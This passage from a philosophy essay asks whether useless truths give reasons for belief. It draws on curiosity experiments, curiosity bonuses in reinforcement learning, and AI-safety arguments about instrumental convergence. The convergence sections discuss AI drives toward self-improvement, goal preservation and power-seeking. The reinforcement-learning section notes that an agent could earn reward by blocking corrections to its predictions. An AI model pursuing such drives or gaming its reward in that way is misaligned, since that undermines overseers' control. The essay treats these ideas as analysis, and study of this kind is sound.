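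They therefore suggest applying the rule to questions instead of beliefs. If a question is junk for you, you ought not to ask or consider it, but if you do consider it, the rule doesn't forbid accepting the answer your evidence supports. To test this, they imagine that someone has hidden directions to a large sum of money in a book of bird trivia, and that you have to read it carefully to find them. You will probably pick up some beliefs about birds on the way. That seems fine, though you would be wasting your time if you stopped to wonder whether barnacle geese lay more eggs than northern shovelers. Even this rule is only a recommendation. They compare asking junk questions to conduct that would earn a professional inquirer a poor performance review but not get her fired.

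This is a good case against Friedman's ban, but it shows only that people may form a belief about a useless matter once it has come up. Kelly claims that they have a strong reason to, which doesn't follow, because someone can be permitted to do something without having any reason to do it. The umbrella case also begins with a question, while Nancy had never wondered about Delaware's official beverage before her friend told her it was milk.

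In a book about resistance to evidence, Simion describes resisting easily available evidence as a kind of epistemic malfunction. This would explain what is wrong with Nancy if she hears her friend and refuses to believe him. Someone who sits opposite a tiled wall and never forms a belief about the number of tiles is less clearly resisting evidence. If she isn't, evidence alone doesn't oblige people to form beliefs, and their interests may help determine which available evidence they should attend to. The dispute about whether to form a belief therefore remains open, and part of it concerns when failing to attend to evidence counts as resisting it.

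### Interests and answers

It is much harder to believe that interests determine which answer a person should accept. According to Selim Berker's handout for a Harvard University seminar, one way of valuing truth that Sosa considers applies only when we become interested in a question. We then want to believe the claim if it is true and its negation if it is false. On this proposal, our interests determine the question, but which answer we want depends on the facts.

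Sosa found a counterexample even to this modest proposal. Someone may be interested in whether his parents care for him, but find the thought that they don't so painful that he wants to believe they do, whether or not it's true. If he has plenty of evidence that they care and none that they don't, he may still know that they do. His evidence seems to be what makes his belief a good one, and a desire for the truth on the subject can't be, because he has no such desire.

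Interests may still affect how much evidence a person needs. Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, says that he knows what he had for breakfast but wouldn't bet on it at odds of a billion to one. If he were 99.999% sure, a bet that paid $1 if he was right and cost $1 billion if he was wrong would lose him about $10,000 on average. Other philosophers who think that knowledge depends on interests usually say that it disappears when the stakes are high, whereas Weatherson says that this happens when the odds are long. On either view, if he remembers eating toast, no bet makes it more reasonable for him to think that he had porridge. The odds could at most give him a reason to stop treating the matter as settled.

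Friedman's principle shows why a person's interests can't determine which answer to believe. It classifies whole questions as junk, so if the claim that Russell was left-handed is junk for Kelly, so is the claim that he was right-handed. The principle therefore forbids both beliefs equally. Yet if Kelly has seen photographs suggesting that Russell was left-handed, believing that he was right-handed seems much worse than believing that he was left-handed. Kelly's interests can't explain the difference, because he has no interest in the question.

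An instrumentalist can easily accept that Kelly had no reason to find out which hand Russell used. She can also argue, with some support from Friedman, that he has no reason to form a belief about it when the evidence turns up. Kelly could grant both points and still say that the photographs give him a strong reason not to believe that Russell was right-handed. He would then not have to show that evidence gives people positive reasons to believe every useless truth it supports, which is the more doubtful part of his argument. The instrumentalist would still have to explain why he has a reason that doesn't seem to come from any of his goals, or deny that he has one and say, as Maguire and Woods do, that the belief would only be incorrect.

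## Does curiosity supply a goal that covers useless truths?

Curious people often want to know things that will never be of any use to them. If everyone were curious about everything, an instrumentalist could say that even the dullest truth serves one of the believer's goals. Kelly and Harman deny that people want truth in general, but they rely on reflection and examples. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on how much people will give up for useless information and which information they want.

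### Paying for answers that change nothing

Kang, Hsu and colleagues, in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning*, gave ten students 50 trivia questions and 25 tokens. For each question, students rated their curiosity, guessed the answer, and could then spend a token to see the correct one. The tokens had no cash value, but spending one meant going without another answer. Another twenty students had to wait between 5 and 25 seconds for each answer instead, and could skip ahead without seeing it. Students in both groups were more likely to spend a token or wait when they were more curious, and the correlation was statistically significant for 28 of the 30 individually.

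Trivia can be useful in a quiz or a conversation. Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, designed a task that excludes such uses. Their 40 participants played lotteries with an even chance of winning 20 cents, and saw each result after about 18 seconds whatever they did. While they waited, they could watch five cards turn over, choosing either cards whose colours revealed the result or cards whose colours meant nothing. The informative cards cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which participants paid only if they won.

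The cards couldn't change any choice, so by Good's formula they were worth 0, and someone who cared only about money would never have paid for them. But participants chose them in 44% of trials. They took free cards more than half the time, and sometimes paid 5 cents, a quarter of the prize. On average they gave up 2.87% of the money they could have won. In a second experiment with 40 new people, the figure was 2.75%.

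In *When knowledge hurts* (Bode, Sun and colleagues, 2023), participants watched flips of a coin whose two colours were worth different numbers of points, but they didn't know which colour went with which amount. They could find out by accepting a couple of seconds of painful heat on the forearm. They kept the points whether or not they found out. The hottest setting averaged 45.8°C, and people accepted it in nearly half of the trials. They were more willing to accept pain when the prizes were larger or further apart.

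Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, conclude that curious people will act to resolve an uncertainty even if they expect to suffer for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes their experiments. In the first, 54 students could pass the time by clicking ten pens, some of which gave electric shocks. When stickers showed which pens gave shocks, students clicked about three pens, including two that gave shocks. When all the stickers were the same colour, so that students couldn't tell the pens apart, they clicked about five.

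Boredom might explain why students clicked any pens, but not why they clicked more when they didn't know what would happen. Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things* considers whether students simply wanted to try one pen of each kind, which takes more clicks when the pens look alike. With five pens of each kind, this takes 2.7 clicks on average if the pens are unlabelled and 2 if they are labelled, which accounts for less than one of the two extra clicks. A second study, in which each student saw ten pens of each colour, also found that students clicked more of the uncertain ones.

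In a third study, participants could click 48 buttons, each of which played either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. People who mostly didn't know which sound a button would play clicked about 39, while people who mostly did know clicked about 28. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards, so they don't seem to have been clicking for a pleasant experience.

So people do want some information that they can't use. But the amount they pay may not measure how much they want to find something out. *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* reports another experiment, in which people paid an average of 1.06 cents for information about uncertain rewards and 0.72 cents for information about rewards that were already certain, when they had nothing left to learn about the reward. The difference of 0.34 cents seems a better estimate of what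 they would pay to resolve an uncertainty.

Most of these experiments also concern things that already mattered to the participants, such as their own winnings or whether a pen would shock them. Studies of other subjects find many gaps in people's curiosity. *Curiosity and the desire for agency* reports that students were curious about 63% of the trivia questions they couldn't answer, or about two thirds if we count two excluded students who were curious about every question. Many people don't care about the details even when their own money is involved. *Real or bogus* reports that 45% of participants would pay nothing to learn which of several lotteries had determined their payment.

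### Why some questions make people curious

In 1994, George Loewenstein proposed that curiosity comes from an "information gap", a difference between what a person knows and what she wants to know. On his theory, a little knowledge about a subject makes people want more, much as a small taste of food can make them hungry. People therefore aren't curious about a subject when they know almost nothing about it, or when they know so much that their curiosity is satisfied.

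Kang and colleagues tested this by asking 19 students how confident they were in their guesses. They fitted the students' curiosity to the formula

$$\text{curiosity} = -0.49 - 0.39P + 4.77P(1-P),$$

where $P$ is confidence from 0 to 1, and curiosity is the number of standard deviations above or below the student's own average. The formula gives −0.49 for someone who has no confidence in her guess, a peak of about 0.52 at a confidence of 0.46, and −0.63 at a confidence of 0.95. So people are most curious when they think they have about an even chance of being right.

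Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, made the theory more precise by adding attention. They assume that uncertainty about a question is unpleasant in proportion to how much attention a person pays to it. If she doesn't mind what the answer turns out to be, the value of satisfying her curiosity is

$$w \times (H_{\text{now}} - H_{\text{after}}),$$

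where $w$ is the attention she pays to the question and $H$ is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. $H_{\text{now}}$ is her present uncertainty, and $H_{\text{after}}$ is how much she expects to have once she gets the information. For a question with two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when she is certain.

Suppose a biographer and Kelly both think there is an even chance that Russell was left-handed. If the biographer's attention to the question is 5, a certain answer is worth 5 to her. Kelly is just as uncertain but gives the question no attention, so the same answer is worth 0 to him. More generally, Golman and colleagues predict that people are curious only about questions they are already asking.

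To test the effect of attention, they gave 838 people online a series of picture puzzles, three of which counted towards a $2 bonus. The last puzzle was the same hard one for everyone. For half of the participants, the other two bonus puzzles were easy, so failing the last one usually cost them the money. For the rest, the other two were hard, so they had usually lost the bonus already. Participants learned that they had missed the bonus before they could ask for the solution to the last puzzle, so seeing it couldn't earn them anything. To see it, they had to click "yes" ten times, without knowing how many clicks it would take.

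Among the 475 people who had failed the last puzzle, those for whom it had usually decided the bonus clicked an average of 5.68 times, compared with 4.34 for the others. In a further experiment, people wanted the solution more just after attempting the puzzle than they did a day later. The solution was the same and equally useless in every case, but people's curiosity about it depended on how much they had recently lost by not knowing it.

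Curiosity of this kind can't provide a reason in the cases that cause trouble for instrumentalists. Nancy's friend may have caught her attention by grabbing her shoulders, but Nancy got the answer at the same time as the question, so she never had an unanswered question to be curious about.

Curiosity also may not favour the right answer. Suppose the biographer sees photographs that make it 95% likely that Russell was left-handed. If she reads them correctly, her uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.29. If she misreads them and becomes 95% confident that he was right-handed, it also falls to 0.29. So if she wanted only to relieve her uncertainty, either belief would do so equally well. Golman and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that people always revise their beliefs correctly. But instrumentalists can't make that assumption, because they are trying to explain why people should revise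 their beliefs correctly.

She can reply that curious people want the correct answer, not just a feeling of certainty. This seems right, since few people who wondered which hand Russell used would take a pill that made them sure of an answer chosen at random. But then the relevant goal is a true belief about a particular question, and Steglich-Petersen already relies on that goal for people who are wondering about something. The psychology explains why people have this goal, but it also shows how often they lack it.

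### People who would rather not know

People sometimes want to avoid the truth. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein 2017), a review of the research, describes an experiment that offered people tests for two herpes viruses. Five per cent of the participants gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the less serious virus, and 16% did so for the more serious one. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never went back for the result, and 23% of that group said they were afraid to.

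In *Cassandra's Regret*, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero surveyed representative samples in two European countries about ten events. Between 85% and 90% of people wouldn't want to know about bad events in advance, and between 40% and 70% would rather not know about good ones, such as the sex of an unborn child. Only 1% wanted to know every time. According to Scientific American, 87% of respondents didn't want to know the date of their own death. The questions were hypothetical, and people might behave differently if actually offered the information, but the herpes study suggests that some would pay to stay ignorant.

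Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero don't count ignorance as deliberate if the person has no interest in the question. The people in their figures therefore differ from Kelly, who doesn't mind whether he learns about Russell. They are more like Max, who cares about his television series and so doesn't want to hear how it ends.

Wanting not to know something creates a problem for anyone who bases reasons for belief on curiosity. If curiosity about something gives you a reason to believe the truth about it, wanting not to know seems to give you a reason not to believe it. Max, who doesn't want to know, would then have a reason to doubt his reliable colleague. The instrumentalist can answer that Max's wish is a reason to cover his ears, not to doubt what he has already heard. But she should then also say that curiosity is a reason to look for an answer, not a reason to believe one, as Kelly already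 says about practical goals.

People also resist evidence they already have, which bears on Papineau's doubt that anyone can do so. Golman and colleagues' 2017 review describes a study in which people with strong views about the death penalty read two pieces of research, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both sides thought the research that contradicted their view was worse. In another experiment, people changed their opinion of their own ability more after good news than after bad news. Few of these people can have decided to ignore the evidence, but they gave it less weight when they disliked it. So people can break the norm "believe what your evidence supports", and curiosity about the subject may not stop them.

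### Building curiosity into a machine

Computer scientists have a practical reason to study curiosity. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that bring it reward. In many tasks, reward is rare. If a maze gives a reward only at the exit, an agent that moves at random may never reach it, and so never learn anything. Programmers therefore often give it intrinsic motivation, a drive to explore that doesn't depend on an external reward. The usual form is a bonus:

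$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{external}} + \beta e.$$

Here $r_{\text{external}}$ is the reward from the task. Before each action, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and the prediction error $e$ measures how far the observation differs from the prediction. The weight $\beta$ determines how much curiosity counts compared with the task.

In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues published the best-known version of artificial curiosity. Their agent predicted only the features of the next image that helped it work out which action it had just taken, so it could ignore things it had no influence over, such as leaves moving in the wind. With no external reward, it learned to get through part of a level of *Super Mario Bros.* So even this artificial curiosity was selective, because its designers had found that curiosity about everything caused problems.

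In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 games and simulations using only the curiosity bonus, and many scored well by the games' own standards. They also showed how the method can go wrong by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture each time. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so it could keep earning a bonus by staying there and changing the channel. The television drastically slowed its progress towards the exit.

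Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.5, static on a screen always gives an error of 1, and the exit is worth 10. The agent earns 0.5 for each step it spends in front of the screen, so after 20 steps it has earned as much as the exit is worth. The table compares the screen with a blank wall and an unfamiliar corridor. "Progress" is how much the error has fallen since the previous visit.

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit | Fourth visit |
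|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall: error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static: error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corridor: error | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Static: progress | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor: progress | – | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A bonus for prediction error rewards the agent for being wrong. The agent earns the most in the corridor on its first visit, when it knows least, and almost nothing once it can predict what is there. A separate training process corrects its predictions after each observation. If the agent could prevent those corrections, it could keep collecting the bonus there. The bonus determines only what the agent looks at, so although people call it curiosity, it doesn't give the agent the goal of predicting accurately.

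In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. As the table shows, such an agent soon loses interest in static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes exploration around random noise as an open problem, and develops a reward for learning progress, partly because neuroscientists have found that people monitor their own progress when they explore. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) notes that measured error can stay level for a while, or even rise, although the model is still changing in useful ways. A reward based on falling error would then wrongly indicate that the model had stopped learning, so the paper proposes tracking changes in the model's internal parameters instead.

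An agent that seeks learning progress has something like the goal of predicting better. But it gets nothing from subjects it can't improve on, or from truths it has already learned. It also has no reason to prefer a truth about star formation to one about grains of sand if it can improve its predictions equally quickly on both. Its goal is closer to a love of truth in general than most human curiosity is, though the agent values the improvement rather than the resulting accuracy.

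Recent work applies the idea to language models, usually to help them with a task. *CDE* (2025) gives a model that is learning to reason a bonus for surprising responses, meaning those to which it had assigned a low probability. This could teach the model to produce strange, inaccurate answers, so *CDE* caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the reward for the task itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a model that learns by comparing several of its own answers to a question. Training tends to make the answers more alike, which leaves less to compare, so the method adds a curiosity reward for less probable reasoning steps. In both cases, the purpose of curiosity is to make the model try more answers, not to make it know more about the world.

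*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) uses "curiosity" in a sense closer to the everyday one. When an agent operating a phone is uncertain in an app it hasn't seen before, it looks up information about the app and writes itself a reference card. It seeks knowledge only about the app it needs to use, so an instrumentalist can easily explain the value of that knowledge. None of these systems gives a model a reason to find out whether Russell was left-handed.

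### Why would anything evolve to be curious?

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked in 2009 where rewards come from. They distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, which measures how well the agent has done by the standard of evolution or a designer. They tested whether it is best to make the two identical, which seems the natural choice. An agent whose fitness depends on eating would then get a reward only when it eats.

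Their simulated agents lived in a small grid with two boxes that could contain food, and an agent's fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, food appeared in the boxes only in the second half of each agent's life. The researchers tested many reward functions by letting agents learn with each one and comparing how often they ate. The best reward functions rewarded agents for opening boxes as well as for eating. Agents with these reward functions learned to open boxes in the first half of their lives, when the boxes were still empty, and were already skilled when the food arrived.

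Opening boxes did not in itself increase fitness, but agents that liked doing it ate more. Curiosity may have evolved in a similar way. Our ancestors couldn't know which facts about plants, animals or neighbours would matter later, and those who enjoyed finding things out would often have had the information they needed. If so, curiosity is useful on average, even though much of what it leads people to learn is useless.

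This account helps instrumentalists in one respect, because it explains how people can come to want knowledge for its own sake even if truth has no special authority. A curious person can want to know what caused the dinosaurs' extinction without expecting the answer to be useful, just as the agents opened boxes without aiming to eat later. The answer satisfies a goal she has, so she has an ordinary instrumental reason to want it. Curiosity therefore gives people a reason to want many truths that don't serve their practical goals.

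But the account predicts that curiosity will have limits. Exploring takes time and energy, so selection would favour a desire for the kinds of information that tend to be useful, not for every truth. In the simulation, an agent that enjoyed opening boxes did better because boxes later contained food. The researchers had no reason to expect the same benefit for an agent that enjoyed counting the squares of the grid. Selection could still produce curiosity about useless subjects by accident, but it gives us no reason to expect people to be curious about all of them.

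The benefits of curiosity to our ancestors don't give an incurious person a goal that she lacks. An instrumentalist might say that curiosity's evolutionary purpose is enough, but this reply has the same problem as Leite's general policy.

### Is an incurious person exempt?

If reasons to believe come from curiosity, an incurious person has no reason to believe a truth she can't use. Kelly's original case already describes such a person, so his objection still holds after curiosity is added to the list of goals, though it applies to fewer truths.

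A modest instrumentalist can accept that result, but a universal instrumentalist can't. Curiosity doesn't cover enough truths to help her, since even a group of students wasn't curious about 37% of the unanswered trivia questions.

Kelly's point that people keep their reasons for belief when they lose interest in a subject also applies to the puzzle experiment. Someone who failed the hard puzzle may be eager for the solution at first and hardly care about it a day later, but the solution will be just as convincing. Her curiosity seems to affect only how much reason she has to click the button.

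People's beliefs don't seem to depend on their curiosity either. In two of Kang and colleagues' experiments, students saw the answer to every question, including those that bored them. Twelve of them took a memory test 11 to 16 days later. Among the questions they had originally got wrong, they remembered more of the answers they had been curious about. The researchers didn't test belief, but there is no sign that the students doubted the dull answers when they read them, so presumably they believed those too and later forgot more of them.

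## Would an AI system with any goal whatever seek accurate beliefs?

People are curious about some useless truths but indifferent to many others. Several writers on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to seek knowledge even if nobody designs them to be curious, because accurate beliefs help with almost any goal. This is part of the case for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. If accurate beliefs on every subject helped in this way, universal instrumentalists could use the point against Kelly.

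### The convergence claim

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Systems that pursue goals, for instance, will tend to model their own operation and improve themselves. In a talk on the same subject, Omohundro claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on a particular architecture as it learned and improved itself.

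Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, combines a similar claim with his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He thinks we can still predict something about such an agent, because some means are useful for almost any goal. One is cognitive enhancement, which he expects many kinds of intelligent agent to want because better reasoning leads to better decisions. He expects them to value many kinds of information for similar reasons. The sand counter, for instance, needs to know where the beaches are and whether a storm is about to wash some of the sand away.

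Yudkowsky (2006), in *Why Truth?*, gives three motives for seeking the truth: curiosity, practical goals and a sense of moral duty. Only the practical motive clearly carries over to an AI with an arbitrary goal. Someone who wants chocolate milk, for example, will want to know whether the local shop has any. Yudkowsky says that a person with this motive will rank questions by how much the answers might influence her choices, how much those choices matter, and how likely she is to find an answer that changes what she would otherwise do.

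He adds that practical goals provide a check on our beliefs. If you go to the shop for chocolate milk and find none, you learn that you made a mistake. Curiosity provides no such check, and he thinks campfire tales of gods and heroes satisfied it as well as the truth would have. So an agent may correct the beliefs its plans depend on and never discover its other mistakes.

### Knowledge an agent wouldn't want

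Bostrom says that cognitive enhancement would help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", but that an agent has no general reason to seek forms of it that are useless to its goals. So he doesn't claim that every agent would seek every truth. In a note, he accepts the consequence of Good's theorem that information is worth nothing to you if you know it will never affect any of your decisions.

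Credences that break the laws of probability can lead someone to buy bets that together lose money whatever happens. Bostrom replies that an agent who doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or who refuses to bet, loses little by having inconsistent credences and saves the effort of correcting them.

Knowledge is also not always worth the resources it takes to acquire and keep. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little need for knowledge of its own, and one that has to spend resources on storage may prefer to know less. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

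He expects an agent to have a very strong desire for cognitive enhancement in one special case, where its goals are fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence, because it might then gain the power to shape the future as it liked.

Even a modest goal can give an agent reason to keep improving its accuracy about a single subject indefinitely. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use spare resources to check its count repeatedly. If each check removed nine tenths of the remaining chance of error, a 1% chance would fall to 0.1% and then to 0.01%. If checking had no downside, the agent would always have a reason to check again. But this would give it no reason to learn about unrelated matters, such as which hand Russell wrote with.

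### Predicting behaviour and justifying a norm

Bostrom and Kornblith start from the same fact, that agents use their beliefs to choose. Kornblith's shopper needs accurate beliefs about toasters, and the sand counter needs accurate beliefs about sand. But Kornblith uses this fact to explain why we should care whether our beliefs are justified, and Bostrom uses it to predict what agents will do. Bostrom writes about intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it for something more normative.

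An intrinsicalist can therefore accept everything Bostrom predicts. She thinks evidence gives an AI reasons to believe things whether or not the beliefs are useful, but she can agree that AI systems will mostly look for useful beliefs. Likewise, Kornblith could be right about the reasons of an agent that never improves its beliefs because it can't see that this would help.

Part of the prediction is also true by Bostrom's definition, because an agent that wasn't skilled at prediction wouldn't count as highly intelligent. The substantive claim is that an intelligent agent would try to improve its reasoning further and gather more information.

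Neither argument covers matters that are irrelevant to the system's goal. If the sand counter came across photographs of Russell writing with his left hand, it might come to believe that he was left-handed, because it used one general system to interpret all pictures, including those that didn't help it count sand. A programmer could add a filter that discarded the photographs, and the sand counter would count just as well.

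### Does competence require a model of the world?

Bostrom's argument is informal. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved related results that don't assume an agent wants accurate beliefs. They show that if an agent performs well in many situations, its choices must contain information about how the world works.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision and receives a utility score. One of their examples is a doctor who judges how much danger each patient is in. She might move to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects, knowing about the treatment but unable to practise on the new patients first. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally after every change of this kind, someone could work out from its decisions which variables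 cause which, and with what probabilities. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate and may omit weak causal connections.

The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in its environment, the best decision must depend on what the environment is like, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment. The theorem therefore covers a doctor who assesses patients but not one who treats them.

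But the proof recovers only the "ancestors of the utility", the variables that affect the score directly or through other variables. If the colour of the curtains has no effect on the patients' health, the theorem doesn't require the doctor to know anything about it.

An agent can also decide perfectly without knowing about some causes of its score. Richens and Everitt describe a variable that changes how widely the score varies but not its average, so changing it never changes the best decision. They treat such cases as rare coincidences and exclude them by stating the theorem for "almost all" decision problems.

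Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that take many actions in sequence. At each moment the environment is in one of a finite number of states, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. An agent's goals are to reach certain states, perhaps several in a particular order. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps of this kind it requires. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine the probability $P$ of each transition to within

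$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes one version. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 70% of the time. Before making 100 pushes, it must commit to the door opening either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. If $k$ is 20, a competent robot picks "more than 20". If $k$ is 90, it picks "at most 90". It changes its answer when $k$ is near 70, so anyone who sees its choices can infer the probability that the door will open.

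Under the 2025 formula, an agent that is optimal for goals of depth 101 estimates a probability of 0.7 to within about 0.065, and at depth 10,001 to within about 0.0065. But if a transition has a probability of one in a thousand, the margin at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. The agent could treat the transition as impossible and still satisfy the theorem, and Richens and colleagues accept that agents needn't learn about rare transitions.

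There is a proof that someone who sees only the choices of an agent with purely immediate goals can learn nothing about the probabilities in its environment. An agent can be optimal for such goals without a model of its environment.

The theorem requires a minimum level of success at every goal, which no realistic agent is likely to have. Richens and colleagues therefore tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but they still yielded a model of the environment with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Nayebi proves a similar result for agents that do well only on average and may choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to agents that observe only part of their environment.

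### What the theorems leave out

The 2025 theorem supports accuracy about everything only for an agent whose goals can concern any state. Such an agent has to know how every state leads to every other. If the environment includes the colour of the curtains, some of its goals are about that colour, so no feature is irrelevant.

The theorem also assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A state that recorded which hand Russell wrote with, as in Kelly's example, would violate this assumption, because nothing an agent does now could change it. The theorem is about what happens when an agent acts, so it doesn't cover that example.

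The proof also doesn't show that the agent has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan, and that they can't draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

Nayebi gives a formula for how strongly good performance rules out mistakes. Suppose an agent has to bet on one of two outcomes, and picks the less likely one with probability $w$. If the more likely outcome has a probability of $\tfrac12+m$, the proportion of its possible success that it loses is

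$$\delta = w \times \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

An agent that bets at random has a $w$ of 0.5. If one outcome is 90% likely, $m$ is 0.4 and the agent loses about 44% of the success it could have had. If that outcome is only 51% likely, the agent loses about 2%. So good results show that an agent can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones when the difference is large, but give little evidence of whether it can tell 51% from 49%. If no goal includes a bet on the question, even the largest error does not reduce the agent's success. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states "never tested by the goals".

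### Designing an agent to ignore things

Engineers sometimes want an agent to ignore whatever doesn't affect its reward, which is usually called state abstraction. Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts describe a delivery robot's situation, giving $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible states. If only three of the facts matter, such as whether the door is open, whether the battery is charged and whether the parcel has arrived, the robot can sort the states into $2^3$, or eight, classes. Each class contains 128 states that differ only in facts that don't matter, such as the colour of the curtains.

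A complete table of the robot's predictions needs a probability for every combination of state, action and next state. With four actions, that is 4,194,304 entries for the full set of states and 256 for the eight classes. The smaller table is much easier to learn, and it loses nothing relevant to the reward if states in the same class give the same reward for each action and each action leads from them to each class with the same probabilities. The second condition is needed because a fact can affect the reward later. If a warning light predicts that the battery will fail, the robot can't ignore it, even if noticing the light earns no reward in itself.

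A value-equivalent model has to predict only how much reward the agent's plans would bring, so it can be wrong about anything else. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that do machine-learning engineering. Such an agent usually has many possible next steps, and running each one takes a lot of computation, so the method lets the agent choose which to run with less of it. According to the paper, a selector that is confident but wrong could steer an agent towards a harmful action without the check of running the step and seeing what happens.

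Other recent work also accepts incomplete models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a world model needn't capture every aspect of the environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) uses affordances, the actions that a situation makes possible, to extract partial models from language models and make an agent's search for good actions more efficient.

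The robot with eight classes will fail if someone asks it to deliver a parcel to the room with blue curtains. Abstraction is consistent with the 2025 theorem because an agent that might receive any goal can't safely ignore any of the ten facts, while an agent with one fixed goal can often ignore most of them. Nayebi proves that, given certain assumptions about how economical agents are, any two that do nearly as well as possible on the same tasks will draw the same distinctions, even if they label them differently. This is a kind of convergence, but it depends on the agents having the same tasks.

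### Would most agents choose to know more?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that an agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow get what he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather spend his time on other things. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery if it stopped to improve its mind.

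He tests the second claim on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about. He represents her desires by giving a random value to each complete way the world might be, without favouring any of them in advance. He then proves that for any two options in a single decision, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other. So if Sia is choosing whether to improve her reasoning, she is as likely to prefer improving it as not.

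With three or more options, Sia is slightly more likely to choose one whose results are predictable. Gallow thinks this may count against cognitive enhancement, since she can't know what she will choose once her mind has changed. He does find some convergence, in that Sia's choices tend to preserve her desires and leave her more choices later.

He also shows that for any option in a realistic decision, infinitely many possible sets of desires would make that option best. Refusing free information is one such option, so the convergence claim can't be true of every goal.

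Random desires are very different from the goals in Bostrom's examples. Suppose Sia has to paint a wall blue or green and can first learn, for free, which hand Russell wrote with. Her desires give a separate random value to each combination of wall colour and Russell's handedness. If she doesn't mind whether she looks, there is an even chance that the information will be useful to her, because the colour she wants will depend on it. It is useless to an agent that wants only paperclips. A simple goal makes most facts irrelevant, whereas almost every fact matters to an agent with random desires. Gallow himself mentions that an AI trained for a task may be especially likely to want to do that task, in which case its goals might be closer to the simple kind.

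Even an agent that wants only paperclips may prefer not to know something. Gallow supposes that Sia is an evidential decision theorist and gives her a choice like the one in Newcomb's problem where such an agent wouldn't look inside the closed box. A perfect predictor has given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand one back, and she can give up 90 to avoid learning what it foresaw. She will end up with nothing if she learns it and nine if she gives up the 90. On the orthodox view of how to plan a series of choices, she should give them up. On a rival view, she could commit herself to handing one back and end up with 99.

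Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. Sharadin considers one account based on probability and another based on fit, and argues that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence.

On Schroeder's theory of reasons, a belief can promote a goal by having even a slight chance of helping. False beliefs can have such a chance too, so this standard doesn't by itself favor accuracy. If a belief has to make success noticeably more likely, truths about sand promote a sand-counting AI's goal but truths about Russell don't.

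### How far an agent's goals reach

The convergence claim is most plausible as a prediction that capable agents will seek accurate beliefs about whatever their goals depend on, when doing so doesn't take too many resources. For an agent with broad, long-term goals, this could include many subjects. It will often be unsure which facts it will need, and Levinstein's way of scoring credences gives it a reason to prefer accuracy even about subjects unlikely to come up.

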